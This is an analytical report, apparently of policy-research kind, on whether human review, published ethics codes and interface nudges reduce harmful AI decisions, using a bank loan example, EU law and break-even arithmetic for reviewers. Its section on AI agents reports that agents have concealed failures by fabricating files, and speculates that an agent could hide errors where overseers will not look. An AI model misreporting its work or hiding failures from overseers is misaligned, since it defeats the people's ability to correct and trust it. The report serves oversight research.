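# Human Oversight, Ethical Principles and Nudges as Safeguards Against Harmful AI Decisions: How Well They Work

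## The three safeguards and what each is meant to prevent

Organisations that use artificial intelligence to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them, usually use three safeguards. A person checks the system's output, the organisation publishes ethical principles and commits to following them, and designers arrange the screen or working routine so that staff are more likely to take care, which behavioural scientists call a nudge. Banks, hospitals, welfare agencies and police forces combine these safeguards in different ways.

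For example, a bank might use an AI system to score household loan applications and recommend granting or refusing each one. A self-employed carpenter with an irregular income applies, and she earns enough over a year to repay the loan. The system's developers trained it mostly on records of salaried borrowers, and it recommends refusal. A clerk must approve any refusal before it takes effect. The bank has also published a policy promising to treat all applicants fairly, and a yellow label beside the score on the clerk's screen reads, "This score may be wrong. Check the documents."

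The clerk can help the carpenter directly by opening her bank statements and reversing the system's recommendation to refuse her a loan. The policy should have led someone to test the system on people with irregular incomes months earlier, when the bank was choosing it. The label can make a difference only in the few seconds when the clerk is deciding whether to open the statements. Because only refusals need approval at this bank, the clerk never sees a loan that the system wrongly recommends granting, and the money goes to a borrower who cannot afford to repay it.

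### The person who checks

Human oversight is any arrangement in which a person can review, correct, stop or decline to use an AI system's output. The reviewer is the person assigned to do this checking, whatever their job title. The bank's clerk is a human in the loop, someone who must approve each output before it takes effect. If the bank had a human on the loop instead, the system would send out refusals by itself while a supervisor watched and could step in, for example by pausing it if refusals doubled overnight. This is cheaper and suits decisions that come too fast for individual approval, but the carpenter would probably get her refusal letter before anyone looked at her file.

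Even a careful clerk who sees one file at a time cannot notice that the system refuses the self-employed at twice the rate of equally reliable employees. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) therefore separate real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone monitors results across many cases and can retrain or redesign the system. They also include a compliance layer, in which an officer enforces legal and contractual duties.

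Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output too readily, is the weakness that most worries researchers and lawmakers. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, as when the clerk approves the refusal of the carpenter's application because the score is low. It can also lead them to miss errors the system failed to flag, as when the file obviously mixes up two applicants but the clerk doesn't look because no alert appears.

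### What European law asks for

Human oversight has spread in large part through law, and Ben Green's survey of oversight policies shows how many governments have adopted it. Two European provisions matter most for the bank.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, the British regulator's guidance on the UK's former version of the article, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A bank that relies on contract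 or consent must still let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

So the bank can have a clerk review each refusal before it is issued, so that the decision no longer rests solely on the machine, or it can automate fully under an exception and offer human review afterwards to those who ask. Adding a clerk beforehand changes the bank's legal position only if the clerk takes a real part in the decision. *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains "solely" as the absence of meaningful and active human participation, and approving refusals without reading them hardly counts as that. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender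 draws strongly on it.

Article 22 may still change. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the European Commission wants to move away from the general ban on fully automated decisions. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, a draft circulated among member states in early 2026 appeared to drop that change. Member governments agreed on their negotiating position on the wider GDPR package on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members agree on their own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

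The EU's AI Act puts the main duty on the company that provides the system. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, and Statewatch's *Annex I* lists those that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except systems used to detect financial fraud. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

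Article 14 does not oblige the bank to have a clerk approve each refusal. It requires prior human confirmation only for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces), where two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this double check for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest requirement, since a clerk can know about the bias and still approve the carpenter's refusal. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. The bank, for instance, sets the clerk's workload and targets.

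Article 14 does not yet bind the bank either. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the group that includes credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product legislation already covers. Legislators delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were running late. A private company's system in use before the new date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a bank that leaves its scoring model unchanged could run it for years outside Article 14. The same regulation also softened a duty that affects the clerk's training. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whereas previously they had to ensure that it was sufficient.

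In September 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection within the EU's own institutions, wrote in *TechDispatch #2/2025* that just including a human "is unlikely to prevent systems from producing wrongful or harmful outcomes". It blamed poor implementation and lack of control over the system, and warned organisations against using the reviewer to deflect accountability. The paper is a regulator's review of existing studies and cases, with no new measurements or legal interpretation.

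The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, and does not conclude that organisations should drop the reviewer. In the bank example, the clerk needs a control that can reverse a refusal, and enough information to judge the case, such as the bank statements and some account of why the score is low. The clerk also needs the authority to overrule the system without fear of a manager's displeasure, and must intend to treat the carpenter fairly rather than just clear the queue. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to presume that the system is deciding by itself and to apply effective oversight accordingly.

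### Stated principles

Stated principles are published commitments to values such as fairness, transparency or accountability, set out in a code, charter or policy. AI codes of this kind multiplied from about 2016. Researchers and executives meeting at Asilomar, California, endorsed a list in 2017, Google published its own in 2018, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019. In theory, the codes and human oversight support each other. The IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that the OECD treated human oversight as a critical element of AI governance and a way to prevent problems from deliberate misuse and unintended uses.

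A principle is supposed to prevent harm less directly than a reviewer does. For the bank's policy to help the carpenter, an employee has to turn "fair treatment" into something testable, such as the share of creditworthy applicants the system refuses for each type of employment. Another employee has to run the test and find the gap. Then a manager has to delay the launch or pay for a better model. If all these steps succeed, the system never recommends the wrong refusal, and the clerk has nothing to catch. But any of them can fail while the policy stays unchanged on the website.

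### Nudges for reviewers and for developers

A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that steers behaviour without forbidding any options or changing incentives much. The yellow label is a nudge, which the clerk can ignore without losing anything.

Nudges aimed at reviewers, such as warnings, confidence scores, colours and the order of information, influence them as they check a decision. A screen's design can steer its user even if no one planned it. The EDPS notes that even the colours in which a system displays a decision can make an operator more likely to accept it hastily. The bank's label therefore competes for influence with the recommendation shown on the same screen.

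Some interface measures go further than a label. The EDPS suggests that, where time allows, operators give their own decision before they see the system's. This is an example of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they can rely on the AI and that, unlike a label, cannot be ignored. The EDPS also describes software for X-ray screening that inserts fictional threats into the images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted each one. A bank could do much the same by putting recommendations it knows are wrong into the clerk's queue. These seeded errors keep the clerk alert and let the bank measure how many mistakes the clerk finds.

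Developer nudges are meant to influence the people who build or configure the system, long before the carpenter applies. A project template might report error rates by type of employment unless the team turns that off, or a release form might begin with a question about whom the system could harm. A developer nudge that works can improve every score the system later produces, whereas the label has to influence the clerk on each new file, even after the clerk has seen it several hundred times.

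### What "effective" means

In the rest of this report, a safeguard is effective if it leads to fewer or less serious harmful decisions than the same system would produce without it. This is close to the definition Gaube and colleagues give for oversight, which they judge by reductions in the likelihood and severity of harm. The EDPS's wider definition also includes accountability.

Comparing results with and without a reviewer is easy to neglect but necessary, because reviewers can also introduce errors. The comparison requires both the catch rate, which is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the false override rate, which is the share of its right outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bank's system recommends refusing 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom would have repaid. A clerk with a catch rate of 40% corrects 40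 of the 100 wrong refusals. If the same clerk has a false override rate of 5%, 45 of the 900 applicants whom the system rightly refused receive loans they cannot repay. The clerk's review therefore raises the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 105, made up of 60 wrong refusals and 45 wrong approvals.

More generally, suppose the system produces N outputs, of which E are wrong, and call the catch rate c and the false override rate f. After review, the number of wrong decisions is (1 − c)E + f(N − E), which is lower than E only when cE > f(N − E). A more accurate AI is therefore harder for a reviewer to improve on. If one output in ten is wrong, the catch rate must be more than nine times the false override rate, and if one in a hundred is wrong, more than ninety-nine times.

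Harms differ in size as well as number. Losing a workshop to a wrongful refusal is not the same as sinking into debt on an unaffordable loan, and a review that produced slightly more errors could still be worth having if those errors were much milder. Reviewers also have different jobs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, from error detection, which is the clerk's task. The most demanding aim is synergy, where person and machine together do better than either alone. This requires the clerk to leave good recommendations in place as well as reverse bad ones.

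The same standard applies to the other safeguards. The label is effective if it raises the catch rate enough to outweigh any extra false overrides. The fairness policy is effective if the bank wrongs fewer applicants than it would without one. The standard also applies to proposed alternatives such as pragmatist ethics, which treats moral claims as hypotheses to test and revise.

People also want human involvement for other reasons. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects the right in Article 22 with human dignity, because it protects a person from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. The carpenter may reasonably want a person to have considered her case even if the answer is still no. A lender may also seem more legitimate when applicants can argue with a person, and the public may want someone to hold responsible when things go wrong.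 Human involvement can meet all these wishes without reducing the number of wrongful refusals. Responsibility can even hide the problem because, as Gaube and colleagues warn, poorly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether the safeguards work. Arguments can show how a safeguard might fail, but not how often it does. Researchers running a controlled experiment usually know the right answers and can compare people with and without the safeguard, so they can measure both catch rates and false overrides, though typically on simplified tasks with little at stake for the participants. Records from deployed systems show what reviewers do in real jobs, but are harder to interpret. If the clerk approves 95 refusals in 100, the system may be good or the clerk inattentive, and the bank seldom learns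 whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Official investigators can reconstruct a failure in detail, including the targets and instructions that staff worked under, but they are usually called in after something has gone badly wrong, so their cases are of little use for estimating how common such failures are. Interviews and surveys can reveal pressures that logs don't record, such as a manager's dislike of overrides, though people may misremember their own conduct or describe it too favorably.

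## Why a person reviewing AI decisions may fail to stop the bad ones

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 laws, bills, court rulings, manuals and guidance documents that tell public bodies how people should oversee algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people cannot do the checking that all these policies ask of them, and that requiring it anyway lets agencies justify adopting bad systems and shift the blame when things go wrong.

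Restrictions on solely automated decisions are the easiest to get around, because an agency can comply by having a clerk approve whatever the system recommends. They also change nothing in courts or child welfare offices, where a person usually makes the final decision already. Many of these laws let people request human review afterwards, but this relies on those already harmed to act, and many of them don't know about the right or lack the means to use it.

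Policies that rely on discretion assume that staff know when to override the algorithm, but in most of the research Green reviews, they don't. They reject accurate advice and follow inaccurate advice. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention. They also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green thinks that requiring "meaningful" review adds little. Under policies that require it, reviewers should be free to disagree, understand the system and weigh all the relevant information. But most reviewers in high-stakes settings are already free to disagree, explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check.

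Green's main example of the second flaw is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, at sentencing. The court knew of doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It also upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score that is not allowed to change any sentence cannot improve sentencing. Because it could rely on judges, the court never had to decide whether the tool was good enough to use at all.

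Green's claim that people generally can't do the checking can be tested with experiments and workplace records. He cites one exception, an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is harder to test, because it depends on what agencies would have bought or built without those rules. In *Loomis*, a court reasoned in the way Green describes, but the case doesn't show how often such reasoning is what leads an agency to adopt a system.

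### The ironies of automation

A standard explanation of why capable people review AI decisions badly comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft. Designers of these systems often regarded the human operator as unreliable and tried to replace the operator with automation. They left the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it failed.

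Monitoring a machine and taking over from it both become harder once it does the routine work. Skills fade without practice, so a once-expert operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner. The operator also takes over when something has already gone wrong, which is when running the plant takes more skill than usual. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must step in suddenly has no time for that. On monitoring, Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

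The irony of automation that matters most for AI is that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this kind of monitoring "an impossible task".

Not all of this applies to the bank clerk in the loan example. The half-hour limit concerns people waiting for rare signals, so it fits a supervisor on the loop better than a clerk who opens a new file every few minutes. The loss of skill applies more directly, because the bank's first reviewers probably assessed loans themselves before the system arrived, while their successors may never have done so. Whether the clerk faces Bainbridge's "impossible task" depends on what the clerk knows. A clerk who sees only the data behind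 the score has little chance of improving on it, but one who reads the carpenter's bank statements has information the system lacked and can find some of its mistakes without being a better forecaster overall.

### Moral crumple zones

Reviewers who fail for these reasons may still get the blame. M. C. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas the operator of an automated system takes on moral and legal responsibility, which protects the system and the people who designed, bought or deployed it.

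*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a 2017 collision involving the destroyer *USS John McCain*. The captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode, not knowing that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer the steering between stations without realising it. A notice showed which station had control, but the type was so small that neither of the two helmsmen saw that it was the wrong station. The ship hit another vessel and ten sailors died. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

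Boeing first blamed the pilots after two 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators later found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system, and found that Boeing had misled the regulator about it, which left the pilots' training materials inadequate. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Arizona prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. When Detroit police arrested a man based on a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy detective work. Green notes that, by the chief's own account, the system was wrong 96% of the time.

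These cases are notorious, so they can't show how often operators take the blame for other people's decisions. An operator who is wrongly blamed may also have been able to help. Green accepts, for example, that the Detroit officers could have investigated more thoroughly. But misplaced blame can also affect later decisions, because managers who can discipline a clerk have less reason to replace the system.

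### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set out four conditions a reviewer would need to meet to reduce risk: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The EDPS later adopted these conditions.

Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory worker beside a robot may need a stop button, while an admissions officer may need only the ability to disregard a ranking. Reviewers lack causal power if the button doesn't work, or if the organisation ignores interventions by default. If a clerk can tick "disagree" only after the refusal letter has gone out, the clerk has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

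Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. The reviewer doesn't need perfect knowledge. A clerk may lack access because the screen shows a score without reasons, or because seeing the score first makes the clerk notice mainly the evidence that fits it. Often the reviewer lacks time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses this limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs needing review, L is the time a proper review takes and C is the reviewer time available. If the bank's system recommends 300 refusals a day and each deserves ten minutes, the reviews need 50 hours. Three clerks with seven free hours each can give each file about four minutes. Patent offices offer some evidence that reviews get worse when reviewers have less time. When promotion cuts the hours that examiners get for each application, they search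 less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

Reviewers have self-control when they can choose any course of action open to them and carry it out. They can lose it because they are exhausted or because of the job itself. If overseeing a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the organisation has designed a job in which reviewers will lose self-control.

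Reviewers need fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other interests. A racist who reviews university admissions could do harm by overriding rankings. A more ordinary conflict of interest arises when a personnel manager has to correct unfair rankings and also invite only the candidates who look strongest. If staff must file a report after every override, some will leave a wrong output alone to avoid justifying themselves.

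On this account, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for dealing with the risk. These conditions help define Elish's moral crumple zone more exactly, as someone whom others hold responsible although at least one of the three was missing. The captain of the *McCain* did not know what manual mode had changed, so he lacked epistemic access to the danger, regardless of the Navy's charges. Sterz and colleagues warn that their account does not define legal responsibility.

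The conditions help diagnose a badly designed job, but they don't show whether a given reviewer helps. The definition of epistemic access requires "sufficient" knowledge, and in the loan example the hard part is knowing which refusals are wrong. An alert, well-meaning clerk with a working override and a full set of bank statements may still be unable to tell the carpenter from a borrower who will default. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much effectiveness is enough in a given setting, a question that takes measurement to answer.

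### When review adds more errors than it removes

The loan example showed that review helps only if it corrects more errors than it introduces. Written with the AI's error rate e, the catch rate c and the false override rate f, this break-even rule is

e·c > (1 − e)·f.

A reviewer can add more errors than they remove when the AI is usually right. In an invented example, an AI makes 10,000 decisions and gets 3% of them wrong. Its reviewer catches 40% of the errors and wrongly changes 2% of the right outputs. (Experiments have to supply real figures.) The reviewer corrects 120 of the 300 errors but introduces 194 new ones among the 9,700 right outputs, so the total rises to 374. Because there are about 32 right outputs for every wrong one, a reviewer who wrongly changes 2% of them would have to catch about 65% of the errors to break even.

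The result changes if one kind of error is more serious than the other. If a missed AI error does five times as much harm as a wrong override, as it might when the AI clears patients who need treatment, the break-even catch rate falls to about 13%. Counting a wrong override as one unit of harm, review cuts total harm from 1,500 units to 1,094, even though the number of wrong decisions still rises to 374.

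With the false override rate held at 2%, the required catch rate rises as the AI improves:

| AI error rate | Catch rate needed if all errors do equal harm | Catch rate needed if a missed AI error does five times the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 4% |
| 5% | 38% | 8% |
| 3% | 65% | 13% |
| 2% | 98% | 20% |
| 1% | Impossible | 40% |
| 0.5% | Impossible | 80% |

If all wrong decisions are equally harmful, even a reviewer who catches every mistake makes matters worse once the AI's error rate drops below about 1.96%. In practice, the false override rate may also fall, because people learn to leave a reliable system alone. But they may then check less, and people tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

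For yes-or-no decisions, the rule means that review reduces errors only if more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right. In the example, 120 of 314 are right, or 38%. If a missed error does five times the harm of a wrong override, one right override in six is enough to break even. An organisation can therefore learn a lot about whether review helps by auditing a sample of overrides, even if it doesn't know the AI's error rate. This also limits what can be concluded from Green's evidence, because overrides that are wrong more often than not increase the number of errors but may still reduce harm where a missed error is much worse than a wrong override.

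Review also costs money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) shows that review is worthwhile only if the chance that an output is right is below 1 − r − k/L, where r is the error rate that remains after review, k is the cost of a review and L is the loss from an error. In the paper's worked example, r is 3.74%, so even free review would be worthwhile only if the AI were right less than 96.26% of the time. The AI is right 97% of the time. The paper concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every kind of decision. A bank might send the clerk only the tenth of files about which the system is least certain. If 20% of those outputs were wrong, a clerk who wrongly overrode 2% of the correct ones would need to catch only 8% of the errors to fix as many as they introduced.

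An organisation can sometimes justify dropping review altogether if it first measures the AI's error rate. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI model drafted 140 briefs with no natural errors. This result put the error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence, and skipping review was acceptable up to 4.5%. As a rule of thumb, the number of audits without an error needed is three divided by the acceptable error rate, or about 67 here. Such a test is harder for loan refusals, where the right answer usually stays unknown.

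At the other extreme, when a system is very bad, almost any reviewer is better than none. Michigan's unemployment agency used software that accused claimants of fraud. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93% of the accusations were wrong when no person had reviewed them, compared with 44% when someone had. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the gap doesn't measure the reviewers' effect exactly. Green would add that an agency shouldn't use a system this bad, with or without reviewers.

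### Why AI agents are harder to oversee

AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for example by editing files, running software or making payments. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents weaken each of the things a reviewer depends on. The user of an agent is usually also its overseer, and has to get a job done while judging whether each action is safe. The agent produces plans, reasoning and records of its actions faster than anyone can read them. Users who must approve one request after another stop paying attention, which developers call approval fatigue. Because the agent now does the work, users also lose the skill to judge it, or never acquire it.

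Mitchell and colleagues describe a danger that was absent from the automated plants Bainbridge wrote about. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, and developers treat those approvals as a sign of success, training will favour outputs that discourage careful checking. In tests, agents have also concealed failures, for instance by fabricating files. An agent that could predict which parts of its work its overseer won't inspect could hide its failures in those parts.

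The break-even rule also suggests a problem with having a user approve every step of an agent's work. If each step has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the user's catch rate has to be more than 999 times their false override rate. If the agent instead presents 50 finished steps together, and errors occur independently, about 5% of batches contain an error and the required ratio drops to about 20. This supports batch review, one of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose. But finding one bad step among 50 is harder than judging a step by itself, and some actions can't be undone once the batch is complete.

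The evidence for this argument is uneven. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defects. That supports the claim about epistemic access. The evidence that overseers lose their abilities over time is more indirect. It comes partly from people's own reports and partly from a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but did not measure whether overseers catch fewer errors. The training loop is a hypothesis. More generally, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks.

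Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while the plan is still running. This is a real difference, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. Their remedies assume that people can do better under the right conditions. They would combine cognitive forcing and seeded errors with regular practice without AI, rotation between duties and enforced breaks. They would also separate reviewers from anyone who benefits from approval. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers at once that an error was a test, as the X-ray screening software does, may avoid some of that distrust.

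### Purposes other than catching errors

Defenders of human review can reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for a person in the loop. Reviewers may correct the system, keep it going or shut it down in an emergency, give reasons for decisions, protect the dignity of the people affected, or bear responsibility. They may also slow the system down, explain it to users, keep a job that automation would otherwise remove, or serve as proof that the organisation has done something.

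These roles call for different powers. A person who corrects errors must be able to change the result. One who gives reasons must understand the decision but doesn't necessarily need the power to change it, and one who takes the blame only needs to be present. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to say which role they intend. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the oversight has worked, and a profession can defend its jobs by claiming to prevent mistakes.

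Most of these purposes are legitimate, but they don't make human oversight a safeguard against harmful decisions. The carpenter may value having a person explain her refusal, but she still won't get the loan. The exceptions are the emergency and slowing roles, which can prevent harm even if the reviewer never spots an individual error. If a software fault made the bank's system refuse every applicant, a signature requirement would delay the letters long enough for someone to notice that every application had been refused. Catch rates measured on ordinary files would not show this benefit. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that the debate concentrates on the professional who uses the system and neglects whether the person being judged can understand and question the decision.

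### Whether better design can fix it

The other main explanation is that organisations give reviewers badly designed jobs. Lawmakers often add a human reviewer on the assumption that human strengths will make up for the machine's weaknesses. This ignores how people and machines change each other's performance. Crootof and colleagues call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after the lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" that engineers once used to divide up tasks.

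American railway rules take a different approach, requiring designers of systems that stop trains automatically to allow for an operator's imperfect memory and limited capacity to process information. The systems must give adequate warning before the operator has to act, and timely feedback on what the automation is doing and why. Companies must also write down their assumptions about human performance so that someone can check them later. Crootof and colleagues present these rules as a success, but caution that such heavy regulation may be less justified where mistakes don't kill people.

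*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) also finds that many failures are beyond the reviewer's control, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls oversight "an organisational design problem before it is an interface one". *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how an organisation can measure the conditions for competent review, for example by tracking the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch and comparing the time they take with the time they have. It notes that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its decisions.

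Green's first claim is that people cannot oversee AI decisions. The strongest version of this claim is wrong, because Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators did find a system's errors. Green says that how far oversight can be improved is an open empirical question, but he expects training and design to help only partly, since judging a prediction can be harder than making one. He also argues that oversight policies contradict themselves by demanding that decisions follow consistent rules and also allow for discretion. That is a fair criticism of *Loomis*, but not of every policy. For example, a bank could tell its clerk to follow the score unless the documents show a relevant fact that the system lacked.

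The break-even rule still applies when the reviewer's job is well designed. Better design can raise the catch rate or lower the false override rate, but the organisation still has to measure both, and measure them again when the AI improves. Better design also doesn't solve the problem of blame, because a better screen doesn't move responsibility from the clerk to the manager who chose the system and set the workload.

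Green's last objection is that some systems have a wrongful purpose, and competent reviewers make them harder to oppose. Better review cannot answer this objection. His example is police facial recognition, which critics reject as a form of surveillance even when it identifies people correctly. Only people who already think a use is unjust will find this objection convincing, and few people object to credit scoring itself. For systems that an agency may legitimately use, Green would require the agency to show before deployment that its reviewers improve decisions.

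## What stated principles and nudges can and cannot do in theory

Stated principles and developer nudges are meant to reduce the number of errors reviewers have to catch. A fairness policy can do this only if employees can work out what fairness requires and will accept the trade-offs. A nudge can do it only if employees would do the right thing once it was easier or more noticeable.

### What principles rely on in medicine

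Principlism is an approach to applied ethics that applies a short list of general principles to cases. It took shape in medicine around four principles: respect for patients' autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. By 2019, at least 84 public and private initiatives had published principles for AI, and many had settled on similar ones. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) warned against taking comfort from this similarity. He argued that principles have influenced medical practice with the help of four supports that AI development lacks.

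One is a common aim. Doctors work for the patient's health and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. Hospitals must also balance their budgets, but under strict rules that protect patients. A company that builds credit-scoring software has its first duty to its shareholders, and the interests of developers, lenders and loan applicants can conflict. Mittelstadt thinks this makes ethical decisions competitive rather than cooperative. In the loan example, a manager who delays the launch for the sake of self-employed applicants is spending the shareholders' money on people who may never become customers.

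Medicine also has a long history of working out what its principles require, often after serious failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the American Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers have no comparable history. They come from many disciplines, work in large teams, and may never find out how their design choices affected people.

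Nobody can deduce a practical rule from a principle alone. Someone has to bring in the facts of the case and choose between interpretations of the principle, so people who agree on the principle may still disagree on the rule. Doctors seldom reason directly from the four principles of medical ethics. They follow hospital policies and precedents that ethics committees and professional boards have worked out over many years. Methods for building values into software exist, but researchers have mostly tried them in universities, and a team that follows one faithfully may still build a product that doesn't reflect the values it discussed.

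The last support is enforcement. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, and the patient can sue. The ACM, one of the largest professional associations in computing, can only expel members, who can carry on working because most countries don't require them to have a licence. Mittelstadt cites research finding that codes changed conduct only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

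Mittelstadt's comparison does not show how much of doctors' good conduct comes from the principles and how much from licensing boards and malpractice suits, which would put pressure on doctors even without a list of principles. The gaps he identifies are also not permanent. He proposes licences for developers of high-risk systems and independent ethical audits, and the AI Act will add legal accountability in Europe once its high-risk rules apply.

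### Meaningless, isolated and toothless

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, is harsher, calling AI principles meaningless because their key terms can support almost any policy. One set from Montreal commits developers to the well-being of all sentient creatures, but a technology can help people communicate and do business while its carbon emissions harm other creatures. A company can pick whichever reading suits the product it has already planned. Munn also calls the principles isolated, because ethics has little place in the industry where they should be applied or in the degree courses its workers take. He also considers them toothless. In 2019, for example, Google announced an outside council to judge its projects against its AI principles but gave the council no power to stop any project.

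Munn concludes that principles are a dangerous distraction because they use up money and attention that could go to better work. He prefers broader attention to oppression and narrower work on accuracy and auditing. But auditors need a standard to audit against, so his alternative would still require some version of the principles. A company without an ethics code also might not spend the savings on audits. Mittelstadt worries that voluntary codes give lawmakers a reason not to regulate. Such codes may have delayed regulation, but the EU still passed the AI Act after the European Commission's expert group published its principles in 2019.

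The charge that stated principles are meaningless has better support. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of AI ethics guidelines by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), found growing agreement on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. It also found substantial disagreement about what each one means, why it matters, whom it applies to and how to put it into practice.

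### How much "be fair" leaves open

Fairness shows the difficulty most clearly because its competing interpretations can be written as numbers. Suppose a bank's risk tool flags applicants it predicts will default, and there are two groups of 10,000 applicants. The base rate, meaning the share who would default if given a loan, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The tool's precision is 80% in both groups, so 80 of every 100 people it flags would default. Its miss rate is also the same, at 30% of those who would default in each group. The bank can truthfully claim that a flag means the same thing in both groups.

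The tool flags 3,500 of the 5,000 future defaulters in group A. They make up 80% of its flags in that group, so it flags 4,375 people in total, including 875 who would have repaid. The false positive rate, which is the share of good borrowers who are flagged, is therefore 875 out of 5,000, or 17.5%. In group B the tool flags 1,750 people, including 1,400 of the 2,000 future defaulters. The other 350 are good borrowers, out of 8,000 in the group, so the false positive rate is 4.4%. A good borrower in group A is therefore four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group B.

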